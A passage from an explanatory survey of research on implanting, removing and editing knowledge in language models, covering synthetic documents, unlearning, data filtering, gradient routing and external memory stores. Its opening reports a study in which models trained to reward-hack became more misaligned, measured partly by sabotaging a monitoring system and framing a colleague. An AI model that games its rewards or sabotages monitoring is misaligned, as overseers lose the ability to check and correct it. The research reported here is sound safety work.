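3. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and rewarded it for passing them. The system prompt described two hacks: ending the program before the tests run, and returning the answers that the tests expect.
4. They averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for behavior such as deception. The other two were the shares of runs in which the model sabotaged a planned monitoring system or framed a colleague for an offense.

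By the usual tests of belief, the documents worked. The model spoke more favorably of reward hacking than the original model did, applied this view in related tasks, and defended it when challenged. It also judged its own hacked solutions more favorably.

But after the model trained on the documents learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen them. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to the level in models that never learned to hack. They also reduced misalignment in models trained on the documents, although one of the two prompts did so unreliably.

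Part of the gap existed before any reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the rate of sabotage in the monitoring scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons the researchers cannot explain. They therefore repeated the comparison without that scenario:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
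| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was about four times as large with the documents. When the researchers fixed the programming problems so that hacks no longer worked, the score of the model with the documents rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from learning to hack. That model also began to hack sooner, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because both groups ended up hacking nearly every time and misalignment stopped rising once they did.

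Jose and Stastny attribute this to SDF being better at forming new associations than at overriding old ones. Ordinary text presumably links cheating on tests with bad character, and 200 million tokens are few compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions in a model's original training. The documents may even have strengthened the link by making reward hacking more salient to the model. Nutter and colleagues found evidence consistent with the link predating post-training. They trained a *base* model on bad medical advice and applied the resulting change to the assistant. At three times its normal strength, the change produced about as much emergent misalignment as training the assistant directly, so the tendency does not seem to depend on post-training. At normal strength, however, it produced almost none.

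To test the other half of the explanation, Jose and Stastny wrote 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. The original model had no strong association between the two, and learning to hack did not noticeably change its ethical reasoning. The model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often after it learned to hack. SDF can influence what a model learns from later training, at least when the model has no strong existing association that works against it.

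The failure may have another cause. In the sample document that Jose and Stastny print, good AI systems find loopholes and tell their developers about them. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using loopholes without requiring it to report them, so a model that fully believed the document could still regard its own behavior as dishonest. However, the model rated its hacked solutions more favorably than the original model did, which is evidence against this explanation. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better.

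They also point out that they used one model and one set of problems, and that training all the weights or using many more documents might change the result. The distinction between new and old associations is a simplification too, since the documents had to link hacking to helpfulness as well as weaken its link to bad behavior. Even so, the experiment exposes a gap in the tests of belief depth, because a model passed nearly all of them and its developers would still have wrongly predicted what it would learn next.

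### Removing what a model already knows

Keeping a belief out is a separate problem, and it matters most for dangerous knowledge. If a model already has such knowledge, developers can try unlearning. A simple method, gradient difference, raises the loss on the facts to remove and lowers it on everything else:

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

Here α sets how strongly training protects other knowledge. Another widely used method, RMU, disrupts the model's activations on the forbidden subject and preserves them on other subjects.

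After such training, a model may answer questions on the subject no better than chance, but this doesn't prove that the knowledge has left the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) strictly defines removal as zero mutual information between the weights and the answer. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights of a model that had lost this fact should not have differed in any predictable way.

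Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They made a model unlearn a collection of facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and asked about the remaining fifth. A model that had lost the information should have done badly, because the retraining did not supply it. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

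recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent with each of three methods for facts that the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 had learned in its original training. Hinton and colleagues had seen a similar recovery in their 20-word network.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the model's tendency to give the right answer to question i is

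sᵢ − c

where sᵢ is what the weights store about that fact, and c is a suppression that applies to the whole subject. Unlearning can lower every answer by raising c and leaving each sᵢ alone. Retraining on some of the facts reduces c, and all the others return. Real suppression can be more selective. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some people's birthdays while still giving others, and retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35 to 83 percent.

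Facts from fine-tuning were easier to remove. When the researchers taught the model random birthdays and then made it unlearn them, recovery stayed below 35 percent with two of the three methods. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that tests that implant facts before removing them make unlearning look better than it is.

Stronger unlearning does not necessarily solve the problem. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six methods and found that they tended to fail in one of two ways. Either emphasizing keywords in the prompt brought back the supposedly erased knowledge, or the unlearning disrupted so much of the model's processing that the model lost other knowledge.

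### Leaving the knowledge out

To keep a model from learning and later revealing information, developers can remove the relevant documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deep Ignorance* that this filtering takes little compute for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, though Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter the data and train again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered out text related to biological threats.

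Their filter had two stages. A keyword search passed more than 90 percent of the documents, and a small classifier judged the rest. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training, and the whole process took about a day and a half on 80 specialized processors. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search flagged, between 8 and 9.5 percent of the total.

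The filtered models scored near chance when they judged each possible answer to a question on the subject separately. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The main advantage of filtering was that it was hard to reverse. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text from the forbidden subject, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles activations on a chosen subject, but had no effect on the filtered models.

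The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to fill the gap with false beliefs. They had a language model rewrite documents on the subject to contain errors, then added them to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. The researchers also altered each document separately, without a shared account of what was false, whereas successful SDF starts from one consistent description of a false world.

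### Collecting the knowledge in removable weights

Filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues can catch 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but at that setting only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A filter that flags fewer documents would keep more harmless biology text but let more hazardous text through.

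Gradient routing is an alternative that tolerates such mistakes better. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed the training rule so that developers decide which text may change which part of the network. In simplified form, the rule is

w ← w − η · m(x, w) · ∂L/∂w

where m(x, w) is 1 if the training example x may change the weight w, and 0 if it may not. The developer sends all updates from a chosen subject to one region of the network, and deletes that region after training. This supplies what ordinary gradient descent lacks, a reason to store a subject in weights of its own.

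The region can also pick up related material that nobody has labeled. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, and that entry also became associated with words such as "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas". They call this absorption. It probably happens because once the region helps to predict text on a subject, the model also uses it for unlabeled text on that subject, so the corrections go there as well. Because of absorption, gradient routing removed knowledge better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. It also worked on a small reinforcement-learning agent that moved toward two kinds of target. Deleting the part responsible for one kind steered the agent toward the other, even when only 1 percent of the training data had labels.

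Shilov and colleagues refined the method. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer, and treat training text in three ways:

| Training text | Weights used to process it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled for removal | All | Reserved weights only |
| Uncertain | All | All |
| Labeled as safe | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

The last row teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end.

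They tested this on a model with 64 million weights that learned stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. They reserved only 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. When even a few Spanish stories got past the filter, a model trained on the filtered data learned much of the language. With the new method, Spanish leaked into the other weights more slowly as the share of unlabeled stories grew, though the model's English worsened slightly more than with filtering. In tests with models of 8 to 64 million weights, the larger ones leaked less.

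In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then retrained it on biology and counted the tokens it needed to predict biology text as well as a model that had never lost the subject:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
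| Reserved weights | 92 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |

Reserved weights were no harder to reverse than strict filtering. But for the same loss of other knowledge, the model lost more of its knowledge of biology than with either filter. Training with reserved weights took about 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. The models were tiny by current standards, so the result is less certain than that of O'Brien and colleagues.

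The reserved weights are the closest thing so far to a row in a database, but they hold a whole subject, which someone must choose before training begins. The method doesn't help a developer who later discovers one false belief about the Eiffel Tower.

### What a model can work out for itself

Both filtering and routing assume that the forbidden knowledge comes from documents about it. A capable model might infer a fact that no document states. Suppose a developer deleted every sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Travel diaries might still mention seeing the tower from Notre-Dame or walking there from the Louvre, and together these remarks would reveal the location.

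In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models can make this kind of inference during training. In five tasks from different fields, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data that contained scattered evidence for a piece of information but never stated it. The models could then state the missing information and use it in new tasks without reasoning step by step. In some cases, the same models failed when they were given the training examples in their prompts instead. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability improves as models do. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they see later.

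AGM, the theory of rational belief change, predicts this difficulty, because giving up p also means giving up some of the beliefs that imply it. Deleting the documents that state p removes only the direct evidence. To keep a model from learning the tower's location, a developer would also have to delete the diaries, which would remove harmless knowledge about the Louvre and Notre-Dame.

It is unclear how much this weakens filtering in practice. Treutlein and colleagues used data made for each task, whereas in ordinary training the clues to a withheld fact may be rare and mixed with unrelated text. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were trained on plenty of general biology but still could not infer the withheld answers. But those models had only 6.9 billion weights, and even without filtering they could barely answer half the questions on the subject. A stronger model could infer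 more from the same filtered text, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each new model.

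## Would storing facts outside the main weights make them editable?

Reserved weights let a developer delete a subject, but only one chosen before training began. If each fact had its own entry outside the main weights, someone could correct the Eiffel Tower's location years later without affecting the Louvre's. Designs of this kind range from notes added to the prompt to agents whose whole world model is a readable program. They make a stored fact much easier to change, but then the difficulty is finding the right entry for each question and getting the rest of the system to act on it.

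### Notes for a finished model

The least invasive option is to put the new fact in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. When there are many facts, a retrieval program like SCR's picks the relevant ones, usually by finding the stored texts whose vectors are closest to the question's. Correcting a fact only requires rewriting a line of text. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, this approach did better on average than every method that edits weights.

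The model still has to use the retrieved text, and small models in 2022 often failed to. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) put retrieved edits in the prompt of a T5 model with 770 million weights. The model answered 49 percent of rephrased questions correctly, and 28 percent on a harder test that included consequences of the edits.

Their own method, SERAC, passes the question and the edit to a second, smaller model, which they trained to answer as if the edit were true. A classifier g estimates the probability that a question x falls under an edit e. SERAC takes the edit e* with the highest probability and answers with

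h(e*, x) if g(e*, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

where h is the second model and f is the original one. This raised the scores on the two tests to 99 and 91 percent.

Most of the remaining errors came from the classifier, which recognized 98.5 percent of the easy questions that fell under an edit but only 85.5 percent of the hard ones. For example, if an edit makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister, a hard question is "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", which falls under the edit without mentioning Johnson. When the classifier missed a question, the original model answered it without the edit. Given the right edit, the second model answered 98.7 percent of the hard questions correctly.

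The classifier can also apply an edit where it doesn't belong. On a fact-checking test, it correctly excluded only 71 percent of the claims that closely resembled an edit but that the edit shouldn't have affected. It represents each sentence as a single vector, which may barely distinguish 105,000 deaths from 111,000, for example. A slower classifier that processed the edit and the question together did better. SERAC also uses only one edit per question. If one edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and another gives Rome a new mayor, SERAC can't combine them to name the mayor of the tower's city.

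### Replacing activations

GRACE stores corrections as activations instead of text. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attached a codebook to one layer of a model. Each entry has a key k, which is the activation that entered the layer when the model made a mistake. It also has a value v, which gradient descent adjusts until it produces the right answer, and a radius ε. For a new input with activation h, GRACE finds the nearest key, and the layer's output is

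v if the distance from h to k is less than ε, and the usual output otherwise

If a new mistake falls close to an existing key and needs the same answer, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius. If it needs a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. In a small T5 model, 1,000 edits needed only 137 keys.

Since the original weights never change, deleting an entry undoes its edit exactly. An edit works as intended only if its radius is large enough to include rephrased questions and small enough to exclude unrelated ones. In models that generate text, GRACE compares activations at the last token of the prompt, which may be a poor measure of whether two questions mean the same thing.

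Correcting one fact this way also doesn't update related facts. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of editing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID. Its answer about the second-to-last pandemic will not change, though it should now be swine flu.

### A second copy of one matrix

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, tried to get better generalization by putting the edits back into weights, but not the original ones. They copied the second MLP matrix, W, in one of the later layers and edited only the copy, W′. For each question the program computes how much difference the copy would make:

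d(x) = |(W′ − W) a(x)|

where a(x) is the vector that enters the matrix. If d(x) is above a threshold, the model uses the copy. The threshold is the smallest d recorded for any edited question, and extra terms in the loss push d up for edited questions and down for unrelated ones.

The table shows scores in percent after 1,000 successive edits to Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, using facts from ZsRE. DEFER is a method based on SERAC, and the MEMIT edits went in as batches:

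| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 69 | 65 | 62 |
| DEFER | 3 | 3 | 74 |
| GRACE | 93 | 8 | 100 |
| WISE | 77 | 72 | 100 |

GRACE retained the edits without changing other answers, but the edits hardly ever carried over to rephrased questions. WISE was somewhat less reliable but generalized far better. The scoring was probably lenient, since the unedited model scored 36 percent, far more than a newer Llama model did in the stricter test by Ren and colleagues.

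Choosing between the copy and the original increasingly limited performance as edits accumulated. For 3,000 edits, Wang and colleagues used several copies and picked the one with the highest d. The three measures averaged 73 percent, compared with 82 percent when the program was always given the correct choice. Locality was 100 percent in both cases, so the difference came entirely from reliability and generalization, which together averaged about 60 percent with the program's own choices and 73 percent with the correct ones.

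Even if the system always used the right copy, each copy would still store many facts in the same weights. Wang and colleagues spread the edits over random subsets of weights to reduce conflicts, but reliability still fell from 98 percent after one edit to 77 percent after 1,000. A developer can easily discard a whole copy, but removing one fact from it raises the same problem as removing one from the original matrix.

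### Training a model to look facts up

All these additions leave the old fact in the model's weights. A model that looked facts up throughout its training might never store them there.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models in this way on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia:

1. GPT-4o marked the specific facts in 1,000 documents. The researchers used these examples, after some filtering, to train a smaller model that marked the rest.
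2. They collected the facts in a database of 54.6 million triples and inserted a lookup into the text before each one. A sentence about Napoleon's birthplace, for instance, would contain a query for (Napoleon, birthplace), followed by the answer from the database.
3. They trained the model to predict the text and the queries but left the database's answers out of the loss.

Because of step 3, training no longer rewards the model for memorizing the fact. Ordinarily the loss falls when the weights encode "Ajaccio", but here predicting the retrieved word does not lower the loss. The model only has to learn when to query the database and what to query for. When the finished model writes a query, a program finds the most similar entry and inserts its value into the text.

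A model with 382 million weights and a database wrote biographies in which 31.9 percent of the factual claims were correct. The same design without a database scored 14.0 percent, and Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0 percent.

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They deleted the entries for 5 percent of the data. By TOFU's statistical test, the resulting system was indistinguishable from one that had never learned those facts, and its other scores did not fall. They expect edits to be just as simple, but they tested only deletion.

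The test is also easier than removing a real fact. The authors in TOFU are invented, so the model couldn't have learned about them anywhere else. In Wikipedia, the program that marks facts will miss some, and the model can memorize those as usual. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights, and switching off the database gives an idea of how much:

| Model with 382 million weights | Correct claims in biographies (%) | Statements completed correctly (%) |
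|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Trained with the database, database on | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Trained with the database, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |

The drop between the last two rows, which Zhao and colleagues emphasize, shows that the model relies on the database. But without the database, it still completed about three quarters as many statements as the ordinary model did. Some of these may be guesses. One statement describes Jaideep Sahni as "an Indian" followed by a blank, and "actor" is a reasonable guess even without knowing anything about him. The rest reflect knowledge that would remain after a database entry was deleted.

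Changing one fact in a database doesn't automatically update the facts that depend on it either. If the database has one row for the Eiffel Tower's city and another for its country, changing the city to Rome leaves the country as France.

### Memory slots that training can update

Memory layers, which Berges and colleagues scaled up in 2024, keep the store inside the network but use only a small part of it at a time. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues replaced one MLP layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of 1 million slots. Each slot has a trainable key and a trainable value. For each token, the layer computes a query vector, finds the 32 keys that match it best and outputs a weighted average of their values. It does this four times in parallel, with different queries.

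Each token uses roughly one slot in 10,000, a much smaller share than that of the active neurons in an ordinary MLP layer, so new facts should have less opportunity to disturb old ones. Yet fine-tuning all the slots that a new fact activates still caused forgetting, because some of them help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot i by how specific it is to the new text:

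score(i) = (slot i's share of all slot uses in the new text) × log((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. For a slot that only nine use, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 at a time for single facts.

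After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts in a row, its score on a different set of questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 71 percent with LoRA and 89 percent with full fine-tuning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) extends the method to memory layers added to already trained models and also reports little forgetting.

These experiments test adding facts, not changing or deleting them, and facts don't match slots one to one. For each fact, Lin and colleagues typically found 100 to 500 slots that the model used both for a question and for every training paraphrase of the answer. They found 477 for the length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban, although updating 25 slots was enough for the model to learn the answer.

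As with neurons, storing only one fact in each slot would waste most of its capacity. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, the 1,024 entries of a slot's value could hold about 270 birth cities. To delete a fact, an editor would have to find all the slots that contribute to it and change them without losing the other information they hold. This is the same kind of problem as editing an ordinary model, though with far fewer weights to search.

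### A table of phrases

Engram, a DeepSeek design described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), makes the right entries easier to find. It gives a language model a large table of vectors. At each position, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the model retrieves those rows. An editor can therefore calculate, without running the model, which rows "Eiffel Tower" uses.

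The formula can assign several phrases to the same row, so Engram uses eight different formulas for each phrase length and joins the resulting rows. Two phrases that share one row will rarely share all of them, but changing a row can still affect other phrases. "The Iron Lady" also leads to different rows from "Eiffel Tower", so editing the rows for one name doesn't change the rows for the other.

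Many phrases also have more than one meaning, so the model needs a way to ignore an entry that doesn't fit. It computes a gate between 0 and 1 from the entry and the current activations, and multiplies the entry's contribution by it:

contribution = α · v, with α = sigmoid(q · k / √d)

Here q comes from the activations, k and v come from the retrieved rows, and d is the length of q. The gate approaches zero when the entry contradicts the context. This is useful for ambiguous names, but it might also suppress a deliberate edit, such as an entry that places the tower in Rome when the rest of the network has learned that it is in Paris.

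The main comparison used two models with 26.7 billion weights each, one of which had 5.7 billion of them in an Engram table. The table raised the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 50.9 to 55.9 percent. Scores on two tests of factual knowledge rose less, from 48.8 to 50.7 percent on TriviaQA and by 0.2 points on PopQA. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the table doing work that the early layers would otherwise do. A model normally needs several layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, and layer 5 of the Engram model resembled roughly layer 12 of the ordinary model.

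These results suggest that much of the factual knowledge stays elsewhere in the network. Cheng and colleagues built Engram for performance, not editing, but the EngramEdit results suggest that an editor can change such a memory with little damage. Deleting a phrase's rows may not remove the facts, because other layers may have learned them too.

### World models written as programs

An agent's world model can be a program instead of a neural network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a Python program that computes the next state and the reward for each action. The agent plans by running the program. The language model revises the code as the agent gains experience, but it does not make the predictions.

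In a game like CoinRun, such a program might contain this rule (an invented example):

```
def is_deadly(thing):
    return thing in ["buzzsaw", "enemy"]
```

If buzzsaws become harmless, an editor changes the second line:

```
    return thing in ["enemy"]
```

The agent then takes the change into account in every plan it makes. It still detects buzzsaws, so another rule could let it use them to cut wood. When Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of a CoinRun agent, they could only make it partly blind to buzzsaws. Partial models in reinforcement learning come close to this separation, but each part is still a network.

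Writing one program for a whole world is hard. According to *PoE-World* (2025), WorldCoder's approach struggles beyond simple gridworlds because it has to search for a single large program that describes everything. PoE-World instead combines many small programs, each of which gives a probability for what happens next:

P(outcome) ∝ p₁(outcome) · p₂(outcome) · …

It learned models of complex Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, from short demonstrations, and an agent could plan with them.

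Combining programs also brings back the problem that an old fact can survive somewhere the editor missed. Suppose an editor changes one program to give the character a 90 percent chance of surviving a buzzsaw, but forgets a second program that still gives 1 percent. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for survival and 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 for death, so the combined chance of survival is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or only about 8 percent. But the editor can search the code for every rule that mentions buzzsaws, which nobody can do with weights.

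This approach works well for board games and other games with written rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system by Lehrach and colleagues that turns rules in ordinary language into a Python simulator. Running the code takes little computation, but *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that repeatedly writing and refining it can take a lot.

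All these worlds have distinct objects and rules that someone could write down. It is much less clear what program would predict how a crowd moves or whether a customer will be satisfied. *Code World Model* (2026) handles a more open visual world by having a coding agent keep the state and rules in code and a neural video model turn them into images. An editor can read and change the rules, but what the video model has learned about how things look remains in its weights.

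### When the store and the weights disagree

A language model's weights still influence its answers when facts are kept in a separate store. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2022 that models trained with retrieval sometimes ignore the retrieved text. In *Believe It or Not*, models often dropped a false claim given in their prompt when challenged, but they often accepted a detailed false account from a web search. This is a risk, because anyone who can add a document to the store may be able to change the model's answers.

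The designers address this conflict in different ways. Mitchell and colleagues trained SERAC's second model only on examples in which the supplied edit was relevant, so it never learned to ignore an edit. Zhao and colleagues try to prevent the conflict by keeping the fact out of the weights. They also point out that when their system gives a wrong answer because of a bad entry or a bad match, someone can trace the error and correct it.

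The network still uses ordinary weights to reason from the facts it looks up, so tracing a lookup doesn't explain what the model concludes from it. After the database returns "Rome", for example, the network still has to infer that a visitor needs a train to Italy. Zhao and colleagues say their method doesn't currently cover questions that require several steps of reasoning, and they consider ordinary retrieval better suited to those. In their comparison, retrieving whole Wikipedia articles also did better than the database at completing factual statements, by 75.8 to 58.7 percent, although the database did better on biographies.

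It is also unclear how much knowledge could move to a separate store. Zhao and colleagues distinguish specific facts, such as the name of Napoleon's mother, from common knowledge, such as the fact that he had a mother. They would keep common knowledge in the weights because it applies in so many contexts. But much knowledge falls between these two categories. For example, the fact that bakers use an oven at about 350°F is specific, but it also affects how a model writes recipes, estimates energy bills and gives safety advice.

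Cheng and colleagues found that, with the total number of weights fixed, their models did best when a lookup table held about 20 to 25 percent of the weights not in use for a given token. Performance declined when the table's share was larger, because a table of phrases cannot replace computation that depends on context.

Lin and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the overlap between facts and skills. They accept that retrieval is the natural choice for facts today, but they also want models to learn from experience, for example by becoming better programmers. It is hard to say what text to retrieve to make a model better at programming, so they would rather store new learning in weights and limit how many weights each update changes.
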